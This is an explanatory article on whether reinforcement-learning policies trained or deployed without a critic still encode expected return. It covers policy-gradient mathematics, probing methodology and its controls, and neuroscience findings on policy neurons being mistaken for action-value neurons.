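# Do policies trained or deployed without a critic still encode expected return?

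## What a critic does, and what it means for a policy to encode return

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat the kinds of actions that brought more reward. In many systems, a neural network called the policy, or actor, picks the actions. During training, a second network, the critic, often predicts how much reward is still to come. Engineers can discard the critic when training ends, and some training methods never use one. Without a critic, the policy still turns observations into actions, but it is not obvious whether its internal activations hold an estimate of future reward.

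Part of the interest in this question comes from AI safety, where people disagree about what reward does to an agent. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward is a signal that reshapes the agent's network, and that trained agents will mostly not come to value the signal itself. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. Such an agent might have no explicit representation of reward. A network could also contain an accurate forecast of its own return without using it. Evidence that an agent represents return is therefore only weak evidence that it pursues reward, and vice versa.

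### Return, value and advantage

One run of a task from start to finish is an episode. The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, that shrinks the later ones:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A return is specific to one run. Policies usually sample their actions and environments can be random too, so the same state can lead to different returns. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent keeps following its current policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state.

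For example, an agent with γ = 0.9 reaches a fork in a corridor. Turning left ends the episode with a reward of 2. Turning right gives no reward but leads to a room where the next step gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. So Q(fork, left) = 2 and Q(fork, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the policy turns each way half the time, V(fork) = 5.5, and the advantages are −3.5 for left and +3.5 for right.

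If the policy improves until it turns right 80% of the time, V(fork) rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.6 and the advantage of turning right shrinks to 1.4, even though the corridor and both action values stay the same. State value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the value that researchers look for inside a network changes during training.

### REINFORCE and the baseline

A policy network that chooses among a few actions ends in one score per action, the logits. A softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is the simplest way to train such a network. It runs a whole episode, computes the return from each step, and then changes the weights θ by

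θ ← θ + α Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

where α is a small step size and π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took. The gradient ∇ log π points in the direction that makes that action more likely. A large return pushes far in that direction and a small one pushes a little.

The fork shows the problem with this. Suppose for simplicity that the two logits are the weights and that the policy picks each direction half the time. An episode that goes right raises the "right" logit by 4.5α (the return of 9 times one minus the probability of the action). An episode that goes left lowers it by α, because a return of 2 is still positive and REINFORCE strengthens the worse action. The average change is +1.75α, so the policy does improve, but individual updates move the logit in opposite directions.

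Subtracting a baseline from the return fixes much of this. With V(fork) = 5.5 as the baseline, an episode that goes right now has a weight of +3.5 and raises the "right" logit by 1.75α. An episode that goes left has a weight of −3.5, which lowers the "left" logit and also raises the "right" logit by 1.75α. The average update is the same as before, but here the noise is gone. In longer tasks, chance events later in the episode leave some noise. Any baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average unchanged. Its expected contribution is b(s) times the gradient of the sum of all action probabilities, and that gradient is zero because the sum is always 1.

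State value is the natural baseline because return minus V(s) is an estimate of the advantage. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, note that weighting updates by the true advantage gives almost the lowest variance possible. V isn't known in advance, so it has to be learned. A critic is a network that learns it by adjusting its predictions towards the returns the agent gets.

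### Actor-critic training with PPO

Once there is a learned V, training need not wait for the end of an episode. The critic can grade a single step with the residual

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At the fork, with a correct critic and even odds, turning right gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5.5 = 3.5, which is exactly the advantage, before the agent has collected the 10. But errors in the critic bias this estimate. If the critic wrongly values the next room at 4, the same step scores 3.6 − 5.5 = −1.9, and training discourages the better action. Generalized advantage estimation, introduced by Schulman and colleagues, adds up the residuals of later steps with weights that shrink by a factor γλ per step. Setting λ = 0 relies on the critic after one step, while λ = 1 gives the full return minus V(s), which is noisy but unaffected by the critic's errors about later states.

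Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the best-known algorithm built on these parts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, describe a loop that runs as follows:

1. The current policy acts for a fixed number of steps, often in several copies of the environment at once.
2. The critic's predictions and the rewards together give an advantage estimate for every action taken.
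3. The optimizer raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the rest, but only within limits. It tracks the ratio between an action's new and old probability. With the usual setting, the objective gives no further credit for pushing a good action's ratio above 1.2 or a bad action's ratio below 0.8.
4. The critic's weights move so as to reduce the squared error between its predictions and target values computed from the same data.
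5. After several passes over the data the loop starts again with the updated policy.

The actor and the critic can be separate networks, as in the paper's simulated robotics tests, or two outputs of one network. When they share a network, a single loss combines the policy and value objectives, so errors in the value prediction also change the layers that the policy uses.

The critic matters a great deal in this loop. Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025), in *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, found that plain policy gradient without PPO's clipping matched or beat PPO on standard continuous-control benchmarks when the critic got more updates per round. When they ran PPO on a simulated hopping robot with far fewer critic updates, the value estimates were poor and the policy never became good. So a critic can be badly wrong about its own policy, and its output can't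 safely be treated as the true expected return.

PPO for language models also uses a learned value function to compute the advantages (*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, 2026). Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops that function and instead samples several answers to the same prompt, using their average reward as the baseline. Evolution strategies make many slightly altered copies of the policy's weights, score each copy by its total reward, and shift the weights towards the copies that scored well.

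### What is left when training ends

A trained policy network uses its weights to compute logits from an observation, and an action is then picked from the resulting probabilities. This process doesn't use rewards, returns, advantages or probability ratios. An engineer can therefore delete a separate critic network without changing the action probabilities. If the policy and critic share a network, the engineer deletes only the value head, the small output layer that turns internal features into a value prediction. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains in its chapter *Policy Gradient Methods* that a value function may help to learn the policy's parameters but isn't required for selecting actions. In *Vector Symbolic Policy Gradient*, Masukawa, Yun and colleagues (2026) treat the critic as an optional training aid for their own method and discard it at deployment.

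Value still plays a part in critic-free training. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that the return in the REINFORCE update is itself a single-sample estimate of Q(s,a). They call such estimates "volatile" because the algorithm uses them for one update and does not keep them for the next episode. Information about return therefore reaches the policy's weights at every update, which makes it worth asking whether even a policy that never had a critic encodes expected return. But their argument is about the whole learning algorithm, and it doesn't establish whether the finished network can forecast return in a new situation.

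However, a policy might not encode V(s), because it can choose actions without it. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so V(s), which is common to all the actions, cancels out. For example, logits of 2 and 9 (the action values at the fork) and logits of −3.5 and 3.5 (the advantages at even odds) both make the agent turn right 99.9% of the time. A policy can therefore act perfectly using only the differences between actions, without representing whether the state's expected return is high or low. It may still compute something like V while comparing actions, or as a by-product of features that it needs anyway.

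### Probes and three different claims

Researchers usually test whether a policy encodes return with a probe, a small model that learns to predict a quantity from the activations of a trained network whose weights stay fixed. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. To probe for return, a researcher runs the policy for many episodes, records the activations at each step and the return from that step onward, then fits the probe on some episodes and tests it on others.

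Even a perfect probe will not predict single returns exactly. At the fork with even odds, the return is either 2 or 9, so a probe that correctly reads V as 5.5 is still off by 3.5 every time. Averaging the returns of many runs from the same state gives a less noisy target. Using the critic's output as the target takes less compute, but then the probe measures agreement with the critic, including the critic's errors.

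A good score can support three claims of increasing strength, and people often slide from one to the next:

- Return is decodable: a probe can predict it from the activations.
- Return is more accessible in the activations than in the raw observation, or than in an untrained network of the same shape.
- Return is in use: changing it in the activations changes the actions.

**Decodable.** A probe may score well because it learned the task itself, not because the model encodes the answer. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, which a probe could only learn by memorizing. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, while a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and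 92.8%. The gap between the real and random scores, which Hewitt and Liang call selectivity, was therefore 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the other. Because the hidden-layer probe did nearly as well on random tags, its success on the real task was much less informative about ELMo.

High selectivity is not enough to show that a representation encodes return, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, takes it as a sign that a representation encodes the probed property. In a game that gives reward only at the end, the discounted return in a winning run rises steadily as the end approaches, so a probe that reads only elapsed time will predict return well. It will also fail to predict random labels, so its selectivity will be high.

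*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) dealt with the same problem in language models. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early positions in the chain, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. The probes still did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent control for an agent is to shuffle returns among states at the same time step in different episodes.

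No single control suits every case, because a control's usefulness depends on how well its designer guessed what shortcut the probe might take. Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), agree that probes need controlled baselines but object that Hewitt and Liang's random task is a poor imitation of language, since the best model for it is a pure memorizer.

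A network can make information about the return easier to decode, but it cannot add information that its input lacks. If the activations h are a fixed function of the observation o, then h carries at most as much information about the return G as o does: I(h; G) ≤ I(o; G). (For a network with memory, o is the whole history of observations.) The weights do contain knowledge about the environment, such as which rooms lead to high returns, but a probe with enough training data can learn that from the returns it trains on. So if return is decodable from the activations, a sufficiently powerful model could also decode it from o.

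Processing can make return easier to read without adding information about it. Suppose an agent is on the left or right side of a room (x = −1 or 1), a key is on the left or right (k = −1 or 1), and all four arrangements are equally common. The return is 1 if they are on the same side and 0 otherwise. Together, x and k determine the return, but no weighted sum of them predicts it better than always guessing 0.5. Now suppose a network has two hidden units that compute x + k and −x − k and replace negative results with zero. Their sum is 2 when the sides match and 0 when they do not, so a linear probe on those units can read the return perfectly.

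That calls for two comparisons. Running the same kind of probe on the raw observation shows whether the network makes return easier to read than it is in the input. Running it on an untrained copy, with random weights, shows whether training contributed, because random units also transform the input, and in the key example a handful of them will usually be enough for the probe to read return. If the probe does better on the trained network than on both the raw observation and the untrained copy, training made return easier to read. Even then, the network may not have computed return as such, since learning to represent keys and doors clearly would also help a probe.

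Probes alone cannot show whether a policy uses expected return, because they only read its activations. An intervention changes the activations, for example by adding a multiple of the probe's weight vector, and compares the resulting actions with what they would have been. Any large enough change will disturb a network, so the control is a change of the same size in a random direction. Return and action also often go together. If an agent mostly turns right when things are going well, a probe for return may have found the direction for "turn right", and pushing along it will certainly change the actions. Testing in states where high return calls for different actions helps to separate the two. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because V(s) cancels in the softmax, so a policy may represent it accurately and still not respond.

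A successful intervention would still leave open what the agent is tracking. *Reward is not the optimization target* gives the example of a goal that is the only red object in training, so any selection for reward is equally selection for reaching red objects. A probe for return in such an agent could instead detect "red thing nearby" and still pass the tests for decoding and accessibility, and intervening on the representation it finds could steer behaviour. Distinguishing the two would require an environment where red objects and reward occur separately.

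## A small policy-gradient learner: what training writes into the policy

For a small enough task, a policy can be a table that holds one logit for each action in each state, with a softmax to turn each row into probabilities. A table lets us work out exactly what policy-gradient training stores. It stores how the actions in a state compare with each other, but not how good the state is. The same arithmetic applies to the output layer of a neural network, though the hidden layers can store more.

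### The gradient for one logit

Write θ(s,a) for the logit of action a in state s. Raising it makes action a more likely and every other action in that state less likely. The derivative of the softmax covers both effects:

∂π(b|s)/∂θ(s,a) = π(b|s) × (1[a=b] − π(a|s))

where 1[a=b] equals 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise.

The policy gradient theorem links these probabilities to J, the expected return from the start of an episode. For a table, the version in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) becomes

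∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s)/(1−γ) × Σ_b Q(s,b) × ∂π(b|s)/∂θ(s,a)

where d(s) is the share of its (discounted) time that the agent spends in state s. A change in the policy also changes which states the agent visits, but the theorem needs no derivative of d(s). Putting the softmax derivative into the sum gives

π(a|s)Q(s,a) − π(a|s) Σ_b π(b|s)Q(s,b) = π(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − V(s))

because the average of the action values under the policy is V(s). The bracket on the right is the advantage, so

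∂J/∂θ(s,a) = d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a) / (1−γ)

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves the same formula. Each logit moves in proportion to how often the agent visits the state, how likely the action is and how much better than average it is. The softmax itself subtracts V(s), even if the training algorithm has no baseline.

The advantages in a state, weighted by the action probabilities, add up to zero, so the changes to that state's row of the table also add up to zero. Training therefore never changes the row's average logit, which is the only part of the row that could store V(s) without affecting the agent's behaviour.

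### Logits as sums of advantages

One drawback of the ordinary gradient is that a good action with a low probability learns slowly, because π(a|s) multiplies its update. Natural policy gradient corrects for this by rescaling the step according to how strongly the action probabilities respond to each weight. Agarwal and colleagues show that in a softmax table the rescaling cancels both d(s) and π(a|s), which leaves

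θ(s,a) ← θ(s,a) + η A(s,a) / (1−γ)

where η is the step size. After many steps, each logit is its starting value plus a scaled sum of advantages. The log-probability of the action is the same sum minus a number that all the actions in the state share. But each advantage in the sum belongs to the policy at the time of that step, so the total is generally not the advantage under the final policy.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) writes the natural gradient update with action values in place of advantages. The update multiplies each action's probability by exp(ηQ(s,a)), then rescales the probabilities in each state to sum to 1. The rescaling cancels V(s), so the resulting policy is the same as with advantages. But if a programmer stored the running sums of Q as logits, one could still read value from the average logit in each state. Two policies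 can therefore behave identically in every state even though only one of them encodes value.

### Two states that differ only in value

Suppose every episode lasts one step. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability and goes left or right. In state 1, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In state 2, going left gives 10 and going right gives 9.

A uniform policy has V = 0.5 in state 1 and V = 9.5 in state 2, but the advantages in both states are +0.5 for left and −0.5 for right. With a learning rate of α, the expected update per visit to either state raises the left logit by 0.5 × 0.5 × α = 0.25α and lowers the right logit by the same amount.

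The two rows also stay equal after this first step. If the agent goes left with probability p, the values are p and 9 + p, but the advantages in both states are 1 − p for left and −p for right. The expected update to the left logit is therefore αp(1−p) in both states. With α = 0.1, the probability of going left reaches 90% after about 66 visits to a state and 99% after about 540.

The slowdown is typical of softmax policies. Agarwal and colleagues prove that exact gradient ascent on a softmax table approaches the best policy if the step size is small enough and every state has some chance of being the starting state. The logits must grow without limit because a softmax never outputs a probability of exactly 1. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that the remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/k after k steps, for any constant step size.

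Both rows of the table end up nearly the same as "always go left", while the values of the two states approach 1 and 10. A probe given only the current state's logits cannot distinguish between these values. The state's identity would be enough to do so, but it is in the observation and no longer in the logits.

### What the size of the return does to single updates

So far the updates have been averages. In REINFORCE without a baseline, single samples change the left logit of the uniform policy as follows:

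| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | +0.5α | +5α |
| Agent goes right | 0 | −4.5α |
| Average | +0.25α | +0.25α |
| Standard deviation | 0.25α | 4.75α |

The average update is the same in both states, but the noise is 19 times as large in state 2. Averaging 361 samples in state 2 gives an estimate as precise as one sample in state 1. With V(s) as the baseline, every sample in either state changes the left logit by exactly +0.25α. Value therefore affects only the noise in the updates, not their average.

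However, noise can change where a training run ends up. Suppose α = 0.5 and the agent goes right on its first visit to each state. In state 1 the reward is 0, so the logits don't change. In state 2 the reward of 9 raises the right logit by 2.25 and lowers the left one by 2.25, which leaves a 1% chance of going left. The agent will now rarely try left, the better action, and each reward of 9 for going right makes it more likely to go right again.

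*Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls this committal behaviour and shows that it depends on more than variance. When two baselines produced equal variance, agents with the lower one tended to repeat whatever they had just done, while agents with the higher one were more likely to try something else. For natural policy gradient, the paper proves that even the baseline with the least variance can lead to a suboptimal policy, while some larger baselines guarantee the optimal policy. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) measures commitment by how fast the probability of all other actions would shrink if the agent sampled one action forever. It finds that a value baseline can ensure that sampled natural policy gradient reaches the optimal policy.

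Noise can also make the table encode value. If both logits start at zero, the first REINFORCE update in a state makes them differ by α times the return. After one visit to each state, one could read the returns from the table. After a few more visits, the state with high returns will still tend to have more extreme logits, so a probe could predict value from how decisive the policy is. This effect shrinks if training takes many small steps, and subtracting V(s) prevents it in this example. A probing study of a policy trained without a baseline should therefore test whether its probe does better than one given only how decisive the policy is.

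### Reading returns from log-probabilities

Even the differences between action values can disappear from a fully trained policy. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, imagine four actions that pay 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor may learn to always choose the third, with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. These weights do not show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first. (Exact updates from equal logits would keep the two best actions tied, but sampling noise breaks the tie.)

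An entropy bonus changes this. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and many training methods reward it to keep the agent exploring. Suppose the agent maximizes reward plus τ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where τ is a number called the temperature. In a one-step task, the best policy satisfies

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / τ, with V_soft(s) = τ log Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

In longer tasks, the same equation holds if Q also counts the entropy bonuses the agent will collect later. The soft value V_soft(s) is the expected return including all these bonuses.

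With τ = 1, the best probabilities for the juice example are about 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%. The two tied actions remain equally likely, and multiplying the differences in log-probability by τ gives the exact differences in reward. But the probabilities would be the same if every action gave 100 more drops. In the two-state task, the best policy goes left 73% of the time in both states, although their soft values are 1.31 and 10.31. So we can use log-probabilities to work out how much better one action is than another, but we still can't recover V(s) from them.

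The equation holds only at the soft optimum, the policy that maximizes reward and entropy together. For any other policy, the gradient for a logit is proportional to

d(s) × π(a|s) × (Q(s,a) − τ log π(a|s) − V(s))

where Q and V are now the soft values of the current policy. Training stops pushing on the logits only when the last bracket is zero for every action, and setting it to zero gives the equation above. Until then, the log-probabilities also depend on the starting weights and on how long the agent has trained. A new agent with a uniform policy over two actions has a log-probability of −0.69 for both, even if one pays 1 more than the other. Someone who reads action values from the log-probabilities of a half-trained agent will get the wrong numbers.

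### Why a neural network may hold more than a table

A neural policy uses the same weights for every state. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) splits the update to those weights into two factors. The first is the change in the logits that would make the sampled action more or less likely, which has the same form as in a tabular policy. The second is the Jacobian, a matrix that measures how strongly each logit responds to each weight and depends on the architecture.

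The first factor never pushes all the logits up or down together. If the last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of hidden features, the weight changes sum to zero across actions. Under plain gradient steps, the sum of the actions' weights therefore stays at its random starting value. So the policy gradient does not train the output layer to compute V(s), and it reaches the hidden layers only through the differences between the actions' weights.

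Hidden features can still encode value, because a feature that helps to choose an action may also predict return. For example, a walking robot may have to step left when it tilts left and right when it tilts right. One hidden unit could measure leftward tilt and another rightward tilt, with the policy using the difference between them to choose the step. Their sum measures how far the robot is tilting in either direction, which predicts whether it will fall and lose its future reward. A linear probe can read that sum even if the policy never uses it.

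Value can also correlate with which action is best. In the two-state task, a network could give both states the same hidden features, since left is best in both. If the rewards in state 2 are swapped, so that left gives 9 and right gives 10, the network has to tell the states apart to act well, and any features that separate them also separate a return near 1 from a return near 10. Even the logits then predict value perfectly, because the policy prefers right only in state 2.

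Some choices require an estimate of return. Suppose at each step of a game the agent can take a cash offer c and stop, or continue and collect rewards later. Continuing is better if its expected return is greater than c. If the offers vary independently of the state, a policy that chooses well has to rank states by their expected return from continuing and compare that return with c on the same scale. This return is the action value Q(s, continue), which equals V(s) if the policy always continues from s. A table would need a separate row for every combination of state and offer, but a network can compute one estimate per state and reuse it for every offer. Song, Yang and Wang, in *Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks*, used reward to train networks with memory on value-based choices and other cognitive tasks.

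The training method can also matter when a network is too limited to represent everything exactly. Agarwal and colleagues show that a natural gradient step amounts to using regression to find the weight change that best predicts the advantages. They also describe a variant that predicts Q instead. The two methods produce the same policy if both regressions fit perfectly. Otherwise, the variant's errors depend partly on how well it fits V(s), so the level of return can influence the weights.

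### Is policy-gradient learning value-free?

Neuroscientists have argued about this question because they use reinforcement learning to model how animals learn. Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, present policy gradient as a simpler alternative to models in which an animal learns the value of each action and compares those values. A policy-gradient learner improves its behaviour directly, "without the intermediate step of value-learning". They conclude that policy gradient explains a number of recent behavioural and neural findings more simply.

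Hayden and Niv make a related case about a different kind of value. They ask whether the brain represents the worth of a single item, such as an apple, on a common scale, and explicitly set aside the expected sum of future rewards. Some of their evidence still bears on the two-state task. They describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues in which people learned to choose the better of two rewarding options and the better of two punishing ones. When people were later offered a choice between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one, they tended to choose the punishing one.

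A policy table leads to the same mistake. After training, the logit for left in state 1 is high and the logit for right in state 2 is low. An agent choosing between those two actions by comparing their logits would take the reward of 1 over the reward of 9. But a value learner that judged each outcome relative to others in the same context could also make this mistake. Hayden and Niv grant that such valuation models can explain similar context effects.

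*Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* fitted a REINFORCE-type model and a value-learning model, with equal numbers of free parameters, to the behaviour of nine mice. The REINFORCE-type model fitted significantly better. This offers some support for policy learning in one task, but it doesn't rule out that the mice also represent value.

Fox and Loewenstein reply that a learner that switches to policy gradient still needs value for every update. Replacing the return in REINFORCE with the immediate reward will generally produce a worse policy. At the fork from the previous section, an agent that learned from immediate rewards would take the 2 and miss the 10. The replacement works in bandit problems because an episode ends after one choice, so the reward and the return are the same. Fox and Loewenstein suspect that the popularity of bandits in behavioural experiments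 has made policy gradient look more value-free than it is. The two-state task is also a bandit, but the gradient derivation holds for longer tasks too.

They also point out that a value-based agent stores values and works out its policy from them when it acts, while a policy-gradient agent stores a policy and makes its "volatile" value estimates when it learns. On this view, the agent includes both the network or table that picks actions and the memory of the episode that REINFORCE needs to compute returns.

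Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, similarly separates the learning phase, in which policy gradient uses cumulative reward to compare behaviours, from the decision phase, in which it need not compare values. Sripada also argues that an optimal policy conveys information about value because it identifies the actions that maximize expected return. That is true, but the policy doesn't convey how large that return is. For example, in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move a third of the time remains optimal if both players also get 9 points regardless of the result.

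Much of this disagreement disappears once training ends. If Bennett and colleagues are right, the learner never built a lasting store of values, so the frozen policy has none. If Fox and Loewenstein are right, the learner did estimate values during training, but freezing the policy cuts off the part that produced them. Both positions allow for a hidden layer that carries value, either because the task requires it or because useful features happen to predict it. Finding return in a frozen neural policy therefore wouldn't refute Bennett and colleagues, nor would failing to find it refute Fox and Loewenstein.

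Watching the frozen policy act would not answer the question either. *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, another study of mice, shows that the value-learning and policy-gradient models it considers can produce the same form of policy. The models differ in how the policy changes during learning, and the study found that simple policy-gradient rules fitted the mice better. For a finished policy, the evidence has to come from its internal activity. Researchers can misread that activity too, because neurons that only learn a policy can pass standard tests for action-value neurons.

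## Simulated neurons that seem to encode action values but do not

Researchers have often reported that neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, encode action values. In several prominent studies, 10–40% of the recorded neurons passed the standard test for this. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) ran that test on simulated neurons, so they knew what each neuron encoded. Neurons that encoded only a policy passed almost as often as neurons that encoded an action value.

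### The task and the two learners

In the simulated task, a learner repeatedly chooses between two actions, each of which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The reward probabilities are fixed within each of four blocks of trials, which come in random order. The probabilities for actions 1 and 2 are 10% and 50% in one block, 90% and 50% in another, 50% and 90% in a third, and 50% and 10% in the fourth. A block ends once the learner has picked the better action more than 14 times in 20 consecutive trials. Each trial is a one-step episode, so an action's value is its reward probability.

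One of the two learners stores an estimate of each action value, Q₁ and Q₂. After each trial it moves the estimate for the chosen action a tenth of the way towards the reward it got, and it uses a softmax over the two estimates to choose. The other learner uses REINFORCE and stores a single number, W. It picks action 1 with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−W)) and then updates

W ← W + α(2R − 1)(a − P)

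where R is the reward, a is 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2, and α is 0.17. At the start W = 0 and P = 0.5, so a rewarded choice of action 1 raises W by 0.085 and P to about 52%. An unrewarded choice lowers W by the same amount.

W cannot store two action values. If the reward probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the average update to W is 2αP(1−P)(p₁ − p₂), which depends on the probabilities only through their difference. For the same P, W therefore falls by the same average amount in the block with probabilities of 10% and 50% as in the block with 50% and 90%, although the better action is rewarded almost twice as often in the second. The learner still does well, finishing all four blocks in 228 trials on average, compared with 174 for the learner that stores values.

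### How a policy neuron passes the test

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated 20,000 neurons for each learner. Each neuron's firing rate was a linear function of Q₁ or Q₂ in the value learner and of P in the policy learner. The neurons fired about 2.5 spikes per trial, with random variation, so the spike count from a single trial is a poor estimate of the underlying rate.

An experimenter cannot observe an animal's value estimates directly, so the standard analysis reconstructs them:

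1. Fit a value-learning model to the sequence of choices and rewards.
2. Use the fitted model to compute Q₁ and Q₂ for every trial.
3. Fit the neuron's spike counts with the regression b₀ + b₁Q₁ + b₂Q₂.
4. Check whether b₁ and b₂ differ significantly from zero, which here means a t-value (the coefficient divided by its standard error) above 2 or below −2.

A neuron counts as an action-value neuron if exactly one of its two coefficients is significant. If both are significant, it counts as a policy neuron when their signs differ and as a state-value neuron when their signs match.

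The first step works even if the learner never had any values, because the model needs only choices and rewards. The procedure correctly labeled 42% of the true action-value neurons, but it also labeled 38% of the policy neurons as action-value neurons. The expected rate for neurons unrelated to the task is 9.5%.

The policy neurons pass because P rises with Q₁ and falls with Q₂. Their activity correlates with both values, but the spike counts are so noisy that often only one correlation reaches significance, and the analysis mistakenly treats the other as zero. If each coefficient were significant a third of the time, independently of the other, 44% of the neurons would have exactly one significant coefficient and 11% would have both. In the simulation, the figures were 38% and 14%.

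Common safeguards did not solve this. Adding the animal's choice to the regression still left 36% of policy neurons mislabeled. Dropping every neuron that correlated with choice left 24%. A third method, which tests the regression as a whole and then classifies the neurons that pass, reduced the share to 12%, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance.

### Slow drift

A neuron can also be classified as encoding action values when its activity is unrelated to the task. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons whose firing rates took a small random step after every trial, and paired them with action values from unrelated sessions. The standard analysis labelled 42% of these neurons as action-value neurons.

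These false positives occur because the t-value threshold of 2 assumes that trials are independent, but learned values and drifting firing rates both change gradually over a block. If both happen to be high for 40 trials in a row, that is closer to one coincidence than to 40. The regression treats them as 40 independent observations, so it underestimates how much the coefficient could vary by chance and inflates the t-value. When the simulated rates did not drift, the share of false positives fell to slightly under 10%, as expected.

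Doubling the number of blocks did not reduce the errors. For random walks, the error rate should even grow with the number of trials, because the regression's statistical confidence increases while the drift continues.

The activity of real neurons drifts enough for this to matter. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein paired values from their simulated learner with recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey doing a different task and the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats listening to tones. 36% of the monkey neurons and 23% of the rat neurons were misidentified as action-value neurons.

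### Two better tests

The proposed remedy for drift is a permutation test. It runs the regression with the values from the neuron's own session, then with the values from hundreds of other sessions. These other values are unrelated to the neuron but change at a similar pace, so their t-values show how strong an accidental correlation can be. A neuron passes only if its own session gives a more extreme t-value than 95% of the others. The test does not screen out policy neurons.

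They propose separating policy from value using the sum and the difference of the two action values. A policy neuron should follow only the difference, while a neuron that encodes one action value should follow both. The sum and difference are uncorrelated if Q₁ and Q₂ have equal variance. In the four blocks, the sums are 0.6, 1.4, 1.4 and 0.6, and the differences are −0.4, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.4, so each sum occurs once with each difference. To remove drift as well, the experiment mixes the four conditions at random from trial to trial, and a colour indicates to the learner which one applies. The regression uses the true reward probabilities and only the later trials, when learning has settled.

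| Simulated neurons | Standard analysis | Permutation test | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode one action value | 42% | 29% | 32% |
| Encode only the policy | 38% | – | 5% |
| Drift at random | 42% | about 10% | 0.2% |

The 5% in the last column is the false-positive rate of the test for the sum, so an experiment would have to find that clearly more than 5% of neurons pass to rule out a pure policy code. The test also depends on a definition whose boundary is arbitrary, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concede. For example, a neuron that followed Q₁ − 0.5Q₂ would pass.

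Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied the permutation test to recordings that Ito and Doya published in 2009, from 214 neurons in two parts of the basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The rats were learning which action brought more reward. The standard analysis, with a stricter threshold of p < 0.01, found action values in 32% of the neurons. The permutation test found them in 3.6%, and about 2% would be expected by chance. The permutation test misses some real action-value neurons, but in the simulation it found about two thirds as many as the standard analysis did, so lower sensitivity probably doesn't explain the whole drop. They conclude that the evidence for action values in the striatum is inadequate, but they don't claim that the striatum has none.

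### The 2021 reply

Three years later, Shin, Jang and colleagues, in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, went back to their own earlier recordings from 27 rats that chose between the left and right arms of a maze for water. The recordings covered three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus, and 2,613 neurons fired often enough to analyse. They used four tests for drift:

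- The permutation test with values from other sessions.
- A pseudosession test, which replaces the other sessions with simulated ones from a learning model fitted to the same animal.
- Fourier phase randomization, which splits a neuron's spike counts into waves of different frequencies, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them up again. The new series drifts as slowly as the original but no longer lines up with the task.
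- A version of the Fourier test that also preserves the original distribution of spike counts.

To check the tests, Shin and colleagues simulated neurons that had no value signal but matched the recorded neurons in mean firing rate and in the correlation between successive trials. With an ordinary t-test, more than 10% of the simulated neurons appeared to encode action values, rather than the expected 5%. With each of the four new tests, about 5% did.

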